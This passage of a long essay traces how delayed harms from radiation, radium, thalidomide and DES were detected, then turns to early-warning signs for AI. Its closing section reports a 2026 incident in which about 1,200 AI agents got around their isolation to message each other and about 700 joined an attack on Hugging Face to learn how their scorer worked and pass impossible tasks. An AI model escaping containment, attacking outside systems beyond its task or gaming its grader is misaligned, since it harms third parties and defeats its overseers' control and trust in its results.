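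*100 years of observation on British radiologists* (2001) followed men who had joined a radiological society and compared their cancer deaths with the number expected from the death rates of all doctors. Among those who joined after 1920, when the first protection rules appeared, the ratio of actual to expected deaths was 1.04 (95% confidence interval 0.89 to 1.21), which shows no clear excess overall. However, the ratio rose with time since joining, to 1.41 (1.03 to 1.90) among men who had joined more than 40 years earlier. There was no increase in cancer deaths among those who joined after 1954, who probably received much lower doses.

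Nobody measured these men's doses at the time. A rough estimate for those who started work between 1920 and 1945 is 1 to 5 Gy over a career. At Mutscheller's limit, they would have reached even 5 Gy in only about seven years.

### The atomic bomb survivors

Latency was easier to study in the survivors of Hiroshima and Nagasaki because each had received nearly all of the dose at a single, known moment. The main study has followed about 120,000 people, including some who were not in the cities when the bombs fell.

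By 1954 an earlier programme of regular medical examinations for atomic bomb survivors was finding little and losing participants, and Doll reports that there was talk of closing it. Researchers had already found more leukaemia among the heavily exposed, but most of the other cancers had not yet appeared, and ending follow-up then would have missed them.

Wakeford and Laurier (2025), in *The importance of data from the atomic bomb survivors*, trace when cancers appeared after the bombings. Doctors noticed the first extra leukaemia cases in 1947, and the excess peaked between 1950 and 1952. Hiroshima's cancer registry recorded more solid tumours among heavily exposed survivors in 1957 and 1958. The main study's first report on deaths, in 1962, found a clear excess only from leukaemia, but its next two reports, in 1964 and 1965, also found a clear excess from other causes. The risk of solid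 cancers was still raised more than 60 years after the bombings.

Estimates of the danger rose as the survivors aged. In 1977 the International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP), whose recommendations most countries follow, put the risk of fatal cancer at about 1% per sievert, a unit that equals the gray for X-rays. In 1990 it raised the figure to about 5%, because of longer follow-up and new estimates of the survivors' doses. It also cut the limit for workers to 0.02 sieverts a year, one thirty-sixth of Mutscheller's limit.

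At 5% per sievert, a single year at Mutscheller's limit would add about 3.6 percentage points to a person's lifetime risk of dying from cancer. This assumes the rays reached the whole body evenly, which they often did not. Still, a radiologist could have run a substantial risk every year without seeing reddened skin.

### The dispute over very low doses

Since 1965 the ICRP has assumed that cancer risk is proportional to dose all the way down to zero, which is known as the linear no-threshold model. Wall, Kendall and colleagues (2006) describe a consensus among protection bodies on which model is best for protecting people at low doses, but the science is less settled.

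The best evidence for the model is the detectable excess of solid cancers among bomb survivors who received less than 0.1 Gy. Doll thought that studies of children exposed to X-rays in the womb supported the model down to about 0.01 Gy. But he accepted that observations on people could not show whether DNA repair or some other response greatly reduces the effect of tiny doses.

Some of the evidence does not fit a straight line. Wakeford and Laurier report that the incidence of solid cancer rises in proportion to dose in female survivors but curves upward in males. For deaths, the curve bends upward in both sexes. An upward curve implies less risk at low doses than a straight line would, so the straight-line model may overestimate the risk from very small doses, even if those doses carry some risk.

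A few scientists argue that low doses are beneficial. *Radiation increased the longevity of British radiologists* (2002), a letter to the British Journal of Radiology, drew this conclusion from the British study. The radiologists had fewer cancers than expected from their estimated doses. But *Mortality of British radiologists* (2005) reports that they had smoked less than other doctors since 1951, and that among those exposed since 1920 the shortfall was confined to cancers related to smoking. They died of other cancers at a higher rate than doctors generally. The radiologists' lower rate of smoking explains the shortfall much better than a benefit from radiation does.

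Direct observation is unlikely to show whether doses as low as 0.01 Gy cause cancer. If the risk of fatal cancer rises by 5 percentage points per sievert, 0.01 Gy of X-rays adds 0.05 percentage points. If a quarter of people die of cancer anyway, a study would need about six million people in each group for a difference that small to be even twice its standard error. It would also have to rule out tiny differences in smoking between the groups.

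None of this justifies the tolerance dose. Most of the dispute is about doses below 0.1 Gy, and a worker exposed at Mutscheller's limit would have received more than that in under two months.

### The radium dial painters

In 1925, the year Mutscheller published his limit, Hoffman reported a strange disease among women who had painted luminous watch and instrument dials at a factory in New Jersey. The paint contained small amounts of radium, and the women shaped their brushes with their lips, so they repeatedly swallowed a little of it. This caused no immediate illness, but 12 of the women had developed persistent jaw infections, sometimes with severe anaemia, and four had died.

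Watching the skin would not have warned the women about the radium they swallowed. Radium behaves chemically like calcium, so some of it settled in their bones. Most of the harm came from alpha particles, which travel less than a tenth of a millimetre through tissue and could therefore destroy bone without reaching the skin. The damage continued after a woman left the factory because radium has a half-life of 1,600 years.

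By 1931 Martland had recorded 18 deaths from radium disease among about 800 women who had worked at the factory. All 18 had worked there for more than two years. Most had severe anaemia, but five had died of bone sarcoma, a rare cancer. Martland compared this 27% with the 0.1% or less found in ordinary autopsies. Doll calls the comparison "hardly fair", presumably because the 18 had already been selected for having radium disease. But five bone sarcomas among 800 young women were far too many to put down to chance, and their bones contained substantial amounts of radium.

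All of the tumours grew in bone that was already badly inflamed, so the case did not by itself disprove the idea that cancer follows visible damage. Martland suspected that idea was wrong. He had read the McCombs' mutation theory and recognised that, if it was right, there was probably no safe threshold.

### Measuring the radium instead of waiting for the disease

In the 1930s the American physicist Robley Evans developed a way to measure how much radium a living person carried. It depends on the fact that every radium atom that decays becomes an atom of radon, a radioactive gas. Some of the radon passes into the blood and leaves through the lungs. The rest decays inside the body, and its products give off gamma rays that a detector outside can pick up. Therefore,

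radium in the body = amount inferred from exhaled radon + amount inferred from gamma rays.

A painter could now learn that she was carrying a dangerous amount of radium while her jaw and bones were still healthy. Her employer could take her off the work, although nobody could remove most of the radium already in her bones.

To learn from the measurement how much radium was too much, researchers needed people who had already been harmed. They compared measurements from 27 exposed people with about ten years of medical observations, and found ill effects only in those who retained 1 microgram or more. In 1941 an American committee set the limit at a tenth of that, 0.1 micrograms. Its members agreed that they would feel comfortable if their own children had that much in their bodies.

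The committee divided by ten, as Mutscheller had, and the choice again rested partly on judgement. But this time the committee had a measurement for each person, and the group included both people who had become ill and people who had not. There had also been time for some of the slow harm to appear. The limit was still essentially unchanged half a century later.

Plutonium was too new to have given anyone cancer, so in 1944 scientists making it for the atomic bomb based their safety limit on radium, because they expected both elements to settle in bone. They calculated that 5 micrograms of plutonium would release alpha energy at the same rate as 0.1 micrograms of radium, and proposed 5 micrograms as the limit for a working lifetime. The next year, after animal experiments comparing the two elements, they cut the limit to 1 microgram, and the Hanford plant, which produced the plutonium, halved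 that.

X-ray workers now wear badges that record the radiation reaching the badge. In one long study of 110,297 American X-ray technologists, the average estimated dose to the bone marrow over a working life was 8.5 thousandths of a gray, roughly what Mutscheller's limit allowed in four or five days. Doses this low don't redden the skin, so a badge is the only way to tell which workers are careless before anyone falls ill.

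## Thalidomide and DES: harm that appeared in the next generation

X-rays and radium caused cancer decades later in the people exposed to them, but two drugs that doctors gave to pregnant women did their worst harm to the children. Thalidomide, a sedative sold from 1957, deformed more than 10,000 babies, although most of the mothers noticed nothing worse than drowsiness. Diethylstilbestrol (DES), a synthetic oestrogen prescribed to prevent miscarriage, gave some daughters a rare cancer about two decades later. Doctors could not have found either danger by examining the women who took the drugs, just as they could not tell from mothers' mild symptoms at Minamata how badly mercury had injured the babies.

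### What the animal tests measured

The German company Chemie Grünenthal published its animal tests of thalidomide in 1956. According to Botting's *The History of Thalidomide*, its researchers gave mice more than 5,000 milligrams per kilogram of body weight by mouth without killing them. Two rival sedatives killed half the mice at doses of 600 and 300 milligrams per kilogram. Mice, rats, guinea pigs and rabbits seemed to tolerate 100 to 500 milligrams of thalidomide per kilogram for 30 days.

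The mouse experiment measured acute toxicity, meaning how large a single dose of a drug must be to kill an animal soon afterward. This is a reasonable proxy for the danger of an overdose. People often killed themselves with the sedatives of the time, so a sleeping pill with no known lethal dose had an advantage.

Grünenthal went further and advertised the drug as completely harmless. A 60-kilogram woman who takes one 50-milligram tablet gets about 0.8 milligrams per kilogram, and mice had survived 6,000 times that dose. This margin covered only harm to the animals that took the drug, and none of them was pregnant.

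The results were also weak evidence about adults. Thalidomide dissolves poorly, and nobody had measured how much of it reached the animals' blood. George Somers, the chief pharmacologist at Distillers, which sold the drug in Britain, warned in 1960 that it might look harmless only because the animals absorbed so little. He later tested a finely ground version in sugar solution, similar to a syrup that Grünenthal was selling for children, and found it highly toxic to mice. Rodríguez-Pérez and Rape (2018), in *Unlocking a dark past*, add that thalidomide put about 60% of patients to sleep but did not sedate mice or rats. Because these animals did not respond to the drug as people did, their survival was not very reassuring.

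The suppliers later argued that companies did not normally test drugs on pregnant animals in the 1950s. Botting's counterexample is meprobamate, another sedative, whose developer reported in 1954 that he had mated treated rats and examined their young. This shows that such tests were possible, though one example does not show that they were usual.

### Seventeen days in early pregnancy

Thalidomide causes most of its visible damage between days 20 and 36 after fertilisation, according to *Thalidomide‐induced teratogenesis* (Vargesson, 2015). Researchers worked this out by asking mothers and their doctors when the women had taken the drug, then comparing the dates with the children's injuries. *Molecular Mechanisms of the Teratogenic Effects of Thalidomide* reports that exposure between days 20 and 24 can leave a child without outer ears. Damage to the arms begins with exposure from day 24,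 and damage to the legs with exposure after day 27. Vargesson cites reports that a single tablet in the sensitive period can cause defects in up to half of pregnancies.

The harm depended on when a woman took thalidomide, which made the connection hard to see. One woman could take it for months in later pregnancy and have a baby with normal limbs, while another could take one tablet in the sixth week after her last period and have a baby without arms. As late as April 1962, Josef Warkany, a leading expert on birth defects, doubted that the drug was responsible, partly because some women who had taken it had normal children. Some mothers of deformed children also said they had never taken it, but they could have done so unknowingly, because some combination medicines contained thalidomide without naming it.

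The rest of pregnancy was not safe either. Vargesson notes that earlier exposure can cause miscarriage and that late exposure damages the brains of fetal rats.

### Whether pregnant animals would have revealed it

Somers gave thalidomide to pregnant rabbits after he heard about the deformed children. In April 1962 he reported that the rabbits' young had shortened front legs. He had used 150 milligrams per kilogram, but later got the same result with 30. The higher dose produced a peak blood concentration only about three times that in patients.

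Results in rats were harder to interpret because the embryos more often died and were reabsorbed, which left smaller litters instead of deformed young. Mice were even less useful for detecting the harm. *Comparative Genomics Identifies Putative Interspecies Mechanisms Underlying Crbn-Sall4-Linked Thalidomide Embryopathy* reports that 4,000 milligrams per kilogram did not cause the typical defects in mice, while 0.5 milligrams per kilogram is enough to cause them in humans.

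Researchers could also miss defects. Laboratory animals tend to give birth at night and eat deformed young before anyone sees them. Small skeletons are hard to examine unstained, and one team found twice as many defects in rats once it stained them. Thalidomide also breaks down quickly in alkaline solutions, so some researchers who found no effect had probably given their animals an inactive product.

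Botting, writing against opponents of animal experiments, has "no doubt" that the tests Britain introduced soon afterwards would have caught thalidomide. *Are animal models predictive for humans?* disagrees, quoting a review which found that thalidomide had caused defects "only occasionally" across about 10 strains of rats, 15 strains of mice, 11 breeds of rabbits and many other animals. A company that tested only mice could easily have passed the drug. Tests on rabbits would probably have revealed the danger, since Somers produced defects in them within five months, although he already knew to look at the legs.

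The British recommendations called for testing drugs in rabbits and in either mice or rats, at three doses. The young were to be removed the day before birth so that the mother could not eat them. The first round could use as few as three pregnant rabbits per group. If a drug damaged one litter in five, all three rabbits would have normal litters about half the time.

*Beyond Body Weight*, a 2026 review, recommends choosing test species by mechanism instead of by convention. This is good advice when somebody knows the mechanism, but nobody could have used it in 1956 to choose a rabbit over a mouse. Testing two very different animals was a sensible substitute.

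### Frances Kelsey's question

In September 1960 the American company Merrell applied to sell thalidomide in the United States. The FDA gave the application to Frances Kelsey, who had started work there the month before. In an account published by the FDA, she recalls that her supervisors thought a sleeping pill would be easy to review. Approval was automatic if the agency did not object within 60 days.

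Kelsey and her two fellow reviewers objected from the start. She thought many of the doctors' reports were more like testimonials than scientific studies, and the pharmacologist asked whether the animals had absorbed the drug. The reviewers found more gaps after Merrell sent additional material.

Early in 1961 Kelsey read a letter in the British Medical Journal from Leslie Florence, a Scottish doctor. Four of his patients had developed tingling and coldness in their feet and hands after taking thalidomide for 18 months to two years. A German neurologist, Voss, had asked Grünenthal about similar cases in October 1959. The company replied that it knew of none, although doctors and pharmacists had been reporting such symptoms to its representatives since April. By the end of May 1961 there were at least 1,300 such cases.

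The nerve damage led Kelsey to ask about pregnancy. Adults could suffer severe damage after a few months on the drug, and a fetus might be exposed for up to nine. Embryos and newborn babies also lack the mature enzymes and kidneys that adults use to get rid of drugs. Doctors had recently learned that the antibiotic chloramphenicol was especially toxic to very small babies, and that hormones given to pregnant women to prevent miscarriage had partly masculinised some of their daughters.

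In Merrell's only study of pregnant women, the women took thalidomide late in pregnancy, to make them more comfortable. Kelsey thought they had taken it for too short a time. The babies' limbs had also formed before the women took the drug, so even a much larger study of the same kind would have found no limb defects.

At a meeting in September 1961, Merrell's own investigators criticised the FDA for obstructing the drug, until someone asked whether it was safe in pregnancy and they realised they had no data. Joseph Murray, the company's representative, argued that so many people had used thalidomide that any problem would have come to light. German doctors had noticed a sharp rise in babies born with deformities but had not yet connected it with the drug. Later that month, Kelsey had still not approved thalidomide. A memo quoted in KevinMD's *How one woman prevented a pharmaceutical disaster*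 (2019) records her concern about the "possible effect on a fetus".

### Whether nerve damage was evidence of fetal harm

In *Thalidomide and neurotrophism* (2018), Soper, Bonar and colleagues make the best argument that thalidomide's nerve damage in adults was related to the limb defects in children. They re-examined bone tissue from 30 affected children. Some bones were missing and others misshapen, but the bone tissue looked normal under a microscope, and the missing parts matched the areas supplied by particular sensory nerves. They argue that thalidomide damaged the embryo's sensory nerves, which would otherwise have stimulated the limb to grow. If so, the same kind of nerve damage caused the tingling feet of Florence's adult patients.

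*Renaissance of Phoenix Drug Thalidomide* suggests another possible link between limb defects in embryos and nerve damage in adults. Thalidomide hinders the growth of new blood vessels, which an embryo needs to build its limbs, and the same effect may deprive adult nerves of oxygen.

Both explanations are disputed, and Kelsey had neither. *Peripheral Nerve Dysfunction in Middle-Aged Subjects Born with Thalidomide Embryopathy* notes that nerve damage in adults depends on the dose, while damage to the fetus depended on timing and could follow a single tablet. Kelsey was worried about long exposure. Merrell could have met that concern by limiting pregnant women to a week's supply, but children would still have been born without arms.

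The nerve damage was a much better reason to doubt the safety claim. It showed that thalidomide could seriously injure people in a way the animal tests had missed, so the clean results of those tests were weak evidence that the drug was safe for a fetus. It also gave Kelsey reason to distrust the applicant. In a May 1961 letter, quoted in UChicago Medicine's *How a courageous physician-scientist saved the U.S. from a birth-defects catastrophe*, she complained that Murray had apparently known about the nerve damage and had not "forthrightly disclosed" it.

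Kelsey called her objections to thalidomide theoretical and "largely based on the fact that there was no evidence that it was safe". She had not been thinking of missing arms and legs, and was very surprised when the news came from Germany. Because the law required Merrell to show that the drug was safe, she did not have to predict how it would be dangerous.

Her refusal kept thalidomide off the American market, but Merrell had given samples to more than 1,000 doctors, who passed them on to an estimated 20,000 patients. A few American children were affected.

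### Three births in Sydney

On 4 May 1961 William McBride, an obstetrician at the Women's Hospital in Sydney, delivered a baby with phocomelia, in which the long bones of a limb are missing or very short and the hand or foot grows close to the body. He had practised for seven years and had never seen a case there, although the hospital handled 4,000 births a year. A second baby with similar limbs was born 20 days later, and a third on 8 June.

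The hospital would have had about 380 births in the five weeks after the first case. If phocomelia normally affected 1 baby in 10,000, a generous assumption, the chance of two or more further cases among those births would be about 1 in 1,400. A coincidence like that will occasionally happen at one of the world's many maternity hospitals. The cluster justified looking for a cause but did not identify one.

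McBride went through the three mothers' notes and found that the only drug they had all received was Distaval, the Australian brand of thalidomide. On 13 June he persuaded the hospital to stop using it. He also asked a professor of pharmacology to test it on pregnant animals, but the professor thought the evidence too weak to justify the expense. Distillers' Australian staff promised to pass on his concerns, but these did not reach the London office until 21 November.

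In December The Lancet published McBride's letter, which reported severe abnormalities in almost 20% of babies whose mothers had taken thalidomide in pregnancy. Normally, about 1.5% of babies had any abnormality at birth.

### The German epidemic

In Germany the cases were scattered among many clinics, and doctors had been seeing them for longer. In 1959 a Munich gynaecologist who had delivered a baby with phocomelia searched the records of a Bavarian institution for disabled children back to 1913 and found no similar case. In September 1961 Wiedemann, a paediatrician, reported 13 children with limb defects in ten months, compared with four in all of the 1950s.

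The increase was also limited to one new pattern of defects. Lenz and Knapp (1962) reported in *Die Thalidomid-Embryopathie* that this pattern affected 0.17% of newborns in Hamburg, while other malformations had not become more common. It was therefore unlikely that doctors were just recording birth defects more carefully.

Widukind Lenz, a Hamburg paediatrician, was sure there was a single cause, but mothers did not always mention the drug. One family gave him a list of ten medicines, and Contergan, the German brand of thalidomide, was not on it.

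Another paediatrician, Weicker, came close to identifying the cause in August 1961. Five of his 20 case histories mentioned Contergan, but he dismissed it because he had been told, wrongly, that Americans used the drug widely, and the United States had no epidemic. His reasoning was good. If he had known that Americans did not use the drug widely, the comparison would have been excellent evidence that it was the cause. According to Kelsey, he had also written to American hospitals asking about such births, and the only reports came from Cincinnati, where Merrell was based.

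The nerve damage indirectly helped here too. Scientific American's *Medical Sleuthing Identified the Dangers of Thalidomide* describes how Lenz, interviewing families in November, heard Contergan mentioned two days in a row. One father suspected it because he had read that the tablets could damage nerves. Lenz began asking other families about it directly. Weicker reviewed his own growing collection of cases and found 34 in which the mother had taken it.

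Lenz wrote to Grünenthal on 16 November, and the company withdrew thalidomide in Germany before the end of the month. The number of deformed babies fell rapidly once the women already past the sensitive period had given birth, a decline that Warkany later called the real proof.

The harm became visible in each child about eight months after exposure, but recognising the cause took far longer. The first affected child was born in December 1956, before thalidomide went on general sale. The child's father worked for Grünenthal and had taken home samples for his wife.

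### The mechanism, half a century later

*Identification of a primary target of thalidomide teratogenicity* reported in 2010 that thalidomide binds to a protein called cereblon, 49 years after Lenz and McBride had linked the drug to birth defects. Cereblon belongs to a group of proteins that marks other proteins for destruction.

In *Thalidomide promotes degradation of SALL4* (2018), Donovan, An and colleagues treated human embryonic stem cells with thalidomide or one of two related drugs and measured about 10,000 proteins to find any that the drugs depleted. Only SALL4, which helps to control limb development, fell sharply with all three drugs. People born with one faulty copy of the SALL4 gene can have missing thumbs, shortened arms and defects of the ears, eyes and heart, and doctors have mistaken some of them for thalidomide survivors. A single dose may deplete the protein for a while,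 which is consistent with the harm done by one tablet.

Donovan and colleagues also found that thalidomide destroys SALL4 in humans, other primates and rabbits but not in rodents or fish. This could explain why mice were a poor choice of test animal. The loss of SALL4 cannot be the whole explanation for thalidomide's harm, because the drug also deforms the fins of zebrafish. *Comprehensive Search for Genes Involved in Thalidomide Teratogenicity Using Early Differentiation Models* describes research that attributes the fin deformities to the loss of another protein, p63. Vargesson counted more than 30 proposed mechanisms in 2015 and thought that damage to new blood vessels was also important.

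None of this was needed to stop the epidemic, but it may help chemists design safer relatives of thalidomide, which doctors now use to treat leprosy and multiple myeloma, a blood cancer.

### Eight young women in Boston

American doctors prescribed DES to pregnant women from the late 1930s. *Adverse Outcomes in Women Exposed to Diethylstilbestrol* (2011) notes that four clinical trials in the early 1950s found no evidence that it worked. Its use declined, but some doctors kept prescribing it until 1971. The trials revealed nothing about cancer, but they were the best early reason to stop, because a drug with no benefit is not worth even a small unknown risk.

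Between 1966 and 1969, doctors at a Boston hospital treated seven young women with vaginal adenocarcinoma, mostly a type called clear cell. Vaginal cancer is rare, usually of another type, and mostly affects women over 50. Arthur Herbst and colleagues added an eighth patient and compared the eight mothers' pregnancies with those of 32 other women, four for each patient. In 1971 they reported that seven of the eight patients' mothers had taken DES during the pregnancy, and none of the 32 other women had.

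Eight patients were enough because exposure was uncommon and yet nearly all of them had it. If DES had nothing to do with the cancer, the seven women who took it would be spread at random among the 40 mothers. There are 18,643,560 ways to choose seven women from 40, and in only eight of them are all seven the mothers of patients:

probability = 8 / 18,643,560, or about 1 in 2.3 million.

The seven exposed patients are stronger evidence than the unexposed controls. *Vaginal Adenocarcinoma*, a review, estimates that about 5% of pregnant American women took DES in the late 1940s and early 1950s. At that rate, a group of 32 mothers would include no users about a fifth of the time, but the chance that at least seven of eight mothers had taken DES would be less than one in 100 million.

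Doctors gave DES to women who had bled or had miscarried before, so perhaps the troubled pregnancies, rather than the drug, caused the cancer. But even in a Boston clinic for high-risk pregnancies, only one patient in 21 received DES, according to Science for the People's *Stilbestrol*. If troubled pregnancies were the cause, we would expect most of the eight mothers not to have taken the drug. *The effects in the human of diethylstilbestrol (DES) use during pregnancy* (1987) also reports that the number of cancers tracked the drug's sales for use in pregnancy.

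### Why earlier tests could not have found it

The mothers did not develop this cancer, so testing or examining them could not have revealed it. The drug had acted on their daughters' reproductive organs while these were forming. Examining the daughters at birth would not have revealed it either, because almost all cases appeared after the girls began to menstruate, most often between ages 14 and 22.

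The animal tests that Britain introduced after thalidomide would probably have missed the harm from DES too, because in the main test researchers killed and examined the young at weaning, before puberty.

Following the daughters for decades would have revealed the cancer reliably only in a very large group. The Boston clinic treated 675 women with DES. If half of their babies were girls and the risk of the cancer was 1 in 1,000, researchers who followed every daughter to age 34 would have had about a 70% chance of finding no cases. The National Cancer Institute's *No Increased Risk for Most Cancers Yet Observed in Daughters of Women* describes a study that followed 4,500 exposed daughters from 1978 to 1992 and found three cases. Herbst and colleagues learned more from eight patients because they started with the cancer and asked about past exposures.

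### What happened to the daughters

Doctors at first feared that a large share of the daughters would develop the cancer. *Epidemiological studies of the effects of diethylstilboestrol* (1989) put the risk at only about 1 in 1,000 up to the age of 34. Herbst and colleagues therefore suggested that DES needed some other factor to cause the cancer.

The risk continues into middle age. *A complete durable response of vaginal clear cell carcinoma with pembrolizumab* gives a risk of 1 in 750 and reports cases as late as age 55. *Cancer of the vagina* (2021) cites a review of 420 cases with a small second peak at about age 42.

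In *Cancer risk after in utero exposure to diethylstilbestrol*, Boekel and van Leeuwen (2025) found that 12,249 exposed Dutch women had an overall cancer rate 0.98 times that of the general population (95% confidence interval 0.93 to 1.04). A cancer this rare can be much more common than usual in a group without noticeably changing the total.

Evidence about the grandchildren of women who took DES is more limited, and many of them are still younger than the ages at which most cancers appear. For thalidomide, Vargesson cites a Swedish study that found no related damage in the survivors' children, as one would expect from a drug that disrupts development without altering inherited DNA.

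### If the diseases had been common

Most thalidomide injuries were visible at birth, while the DES cancers took about two decades to appear. Doctors noticed both because they had hardly ever seen such cases before. The leukaemias of early radiologists had stood out for a similar reason.

In Hamburg, thalidomide caused extra birth defects in 0.17% of newborns. McBride's hospital had 4,000 births a year and a normal rate of 1.5%. If the drug had caused the same increase there, but in ordinary kinds of defects, the yearly total would have risen from about 60 to 67, a change that often happens by chance. A comparison of women who took the drug with those who did not would still have shown a large difference, but nobody would have had a reason to make it. Thalidomide also caused heart defects and miscarriages, which doctors connected with the drug only after the missing limbs had drawn attention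 to it.

For DES, there is a real comparison. *Prenatal diethylstilbestrol exposure and cancer risk in women* found that exposed daughters had 27.6 times the expected rate of clear cell cancer and 1.17 times the expected rate of breast cancer. If a share *p* of all mothers took the drug and it multiplies the risk of a disease by *R*, then

share of patients whose mothers took it = *pR* / (1 − *p* + *pR*).

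With *p* at 5%, this gives:

| Effect of DES on the disease | Patients per 1,000 whose mothers took DES |
|---|---|
| None | 50 |
| 1.17 times the risk | 58 |
| 27.6 times the risk | 592 |

Even with 1,000 breast cancer patients, a difference between 50 and 58 could easily be due to chance. Yet if one woman in eight gets breast cancer, a 17% increase would mean about 20 extra cases per 1,000 exposed daughters, about 20 times the number of clear cell cancers. It is still unclear whether this increase is real. When the same study compared the daughters with unexposed women, the increase was only 5% and could have been zero. The Dutch study found no increase.

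Other common harms are better established. *Adverse Outcomes in Women Exposed to Diethylstilbestrol* estimates that 33% of exposed daughters had experienced infertility by age 45, compared with 16% of unexposed women. That is more than 100 extra cases of infertility for every clear cell cancer, but infertility has many causes, and a doctor treating it would have had little reason to ask what the patient's mother took while pregnant with her.

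Drug companies still learn about many such harms only after a drug is on sale. Waggoner and Lyerly, in *Clinical Trials in Pregnancy and the “Shadows of Thalidomide”*, report that researchers routinely exclude pregnant women from trials, partly as a legacy of the disaster. This protects the women during the trial, but many will take the drug later, when nobody is comparing their children with children who weren't exposed to it.

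## Warning signs in AI systems

AI developers, like drug companies, test a product before release and then learn more once many people are using it. Nobody can yet explain in detail why an AI system behaves as it does, so these tests are proxies for its hazards. Some writers on AI use the term "canary" for an early warning sign, but they disagree about what a canary should detect and whether anyone would know how to respond to it.

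### Canaries for progress

Cremer and Whittlestone (2021), in *Artificial Canaries*, proposed a way to choose early warning signs of major advances in AI:

1. Pick an event that matters, and ask experts to name the milestones on the way to it.
2. Map which milestones depend on which.
3. Find the milestones that underlie many others, and watch those. These are the canaries.

One of their hypothetical illustrations is voter manipulation. Researchers would first ask people who run online political campaigns what limits their influence. Suppose they answer that voters stop replying once they realise they are talking to a bot. Experts in machine learning, language development and evolutionary biology would then list the language skills a more convincing bot needs and draw arrows between them, voting where they could not agree. A skill becomes a canary if many arrows lead out of it, or if the later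 skills cannot be reached without it.

Cremer and Whittlestone took a second map further. Its event was high-level machine intelligence, meaning AI that performs as well as an average adult on the mental abilities that economically relevant tasks require. Cremer had interviewed 25 experts about what kept existing methods from reaching that level. The two authors turned the limitations into milestones and drew the arrows themselves, which gave three candidates:

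| Canary | Meaning | What it might unlock |
|---|---|---|
| Variable binding | Breaking an input into separate parts that can be recombined, as *x* in algebra can stand for any number | Grammar, mathematical reasoning, forming concepts, flexible memory |
| Flexible memory | Storing, recognising and reusing knowledge | Learning from changing data, learning continually, revising old interpretations |
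| Positing unobservables | Using concepts that are not visible in a scene, such as number or intention | Reasoning about causes |

In Cremer and Whittlestone's map, variable binding leads directly to at least four other milestones and, through flexible memory, to three more. That makes it an obvious milestone to watch, but the count depends partly on how finely the experts divide capabilities. If they had split mathematical reasoning into algebra, geometry and logic, variable binding would have led directly to two more milestones without any change in AI. Cremer and Whittlestone expected revisions of this kind and called their map "far from definitive".

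If a map of milestones correctly shows that a later capability depends on a canary, and there is no other route to that capability, it cannot arrive before the canary does. The method would then have perfect sensitivity. Its predictive value could still be poor, because the other prerequisites may not follow soon. Cremer and Whittlestone preferred false alarms to missed ones and suggested a low threshold for calling something a canary. They also acknowledged that progress after the alarm might be too fast to leave much lead time, and that a good map could help researchers reach the milestones sooner.

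A miner's canary collapses because it is already breathing the gas. An AI canary such as flexible memory shows that a capability is getting closer but does no harm by itself, so in principle it can give an earlier warning, before anyone is hurt. But experts must choose the event they want warning of before they can map what leads to it, so the method cannot reveal a hazard that nobody has thought of. Flexible memory is also harder to recognize than a collapsed bird, because experts would first have to agree on a test for it.

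### Warnings that nobody can interpret

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares want to halt development of the most advanced AI, and they doubt that warnings will make it safe to continue. In *Won't there be early warnings researchers can use to identify problems?*, from the online resources for their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that a warning helps only people who can interpret it and know how to respond.

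Yudkowsky and Soares begin by comparing AI, a young field, with spacecraft engineering, a mature one. When a fire killed the crew of Apollo 1, NASA's engineers understood every component of the spacecraft and could trace the probable cause to damaged wiring near a leaky cooling line. AI companies can't trace bad behaviour this way because they train their models instead of assembling them from parts they understand. They retrain the model until the behaviour becomes rare. Other fields matured by trial and error, but Yudkowsky and Soares think that superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, would kill everyone the first time it went wrong.

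*Will there be warning shots?*, from the same resources, compares the present situation to that of alchemists watching their colleagues go mad from mercury poisoning. The alchemists can see that something is wrong, but they don't know which substance to stop using.

Yudkowsky and Soares also expect the signs to remain unclear. The damage an AI does is not proportional to its progress towards superintelligence, and people get used to each small step. Developers have an incentive to play down worrying results, even to themselves.

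Their other analogy is the submersible *Titan*, in which OceanGate took paying customers to the wreck of the *Titanic*. Critics warned that its carbon-fibre hull might fail. OceanGate replied that it was monitoring the hull with acoustic sensors and with strain gauges, which measure how much a material deforms. In July 2022 people on board heard a loud bang, and the strain readings changed permanently. The company kept diving, and eleven months later the hull imploded, killing all five people inside. Yudkowsky and Soares think that with a mature theory of carbon-fibre hulls, OceanGate might have known which readings were dangerous.

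### What the Titan's gauges showed

The US National Transportation Safety Board's investigation report, *Hull Failure and Implosion of Submersible Titan* (2025), confirms the main facts. The bang came on 15 July 2022, at the end of dive 80, with a burst of acoustic activity and a jump in strain. *Titan* reached the *Titanic* twice more that month and imploded on dive 88, on 18 June 2023.

The investigation suggests that existing theory would have given OceanGate good reason to stop diving. The company plotted strain against time, which made dives difficult to compare. The pressure on a hull depends on its depth, so the NTSB used the standard method of plotting strain against depth. Before the bang, strain had risen in a straight line with depth. On the next three dives, the line bent in the first 500 metres, which suggested that layers of the hull had separated. The NTSB concluded that *Titan*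 should have gone out of service immediately after dive 80.

The acoustic alarm fits the analogy better. OceanGate based it on the noises of an earlier hull and some small models, and assumed the new hull would sound like them as it weakened. But OceanGate had built the new hull by a different process, and in the dives after the bang the hull never made the sounds that would have set off the alarm. According to the Transportation Safety Board of Canada's 2026 *Marine transportation safety investigation report M23A0169*, OceanGate had not shown that the alarm would consistently leave enough time to surface.

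After the readings changed, *Titan*'s hull survived two more dives to full depth without any further change in them. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore overstate the danger when they say the changed readings probably meant the hull was on the verge of collapse. The NTSB found that the hull must have suffered additional damage later, of unknown origin. OceanGate had left *Titan* outdoors in freezing weather and then towed it about 2,900 nautical miles across open sea. The company analysed acoustic data only from dives, so it could not have detected damage from either. The Canadian investigators thought damage had probably built up with each dive. The implosion destroyed the data from the last dive, so even in a fairly mature field the experts could not settle exactly what had happened.

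OceanGate also had a warning that needed no interpretation. In January 2018 its director of marine operations, David Lochridge, reported visible flaws in the earlier hull, and the company dismissed him within days. In 2019 the company found that this hull was damaged and had to replace it. The dismissal, which Yudkowsky and Soares also mention, may be the closer parallel to AI, because better theory does not help if a company does not want to stop.

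### Two incidents in July 2026

Two incidents in the summer of 2026 provide a more direct test of how people respond to warnings about AI. Both involved AI agents, which are systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision, and both began during tests of the agents' ability to attack computer systems.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, sent investigators to OpenAI with a colleague from Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents found a way to exchange messages, although OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated from one another, and that about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The test had mistakenly given many of them impossible tasks. They seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they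 could get a passing score anyway. Agents joined in despite recognising that the attack was outside their assigned tasks.

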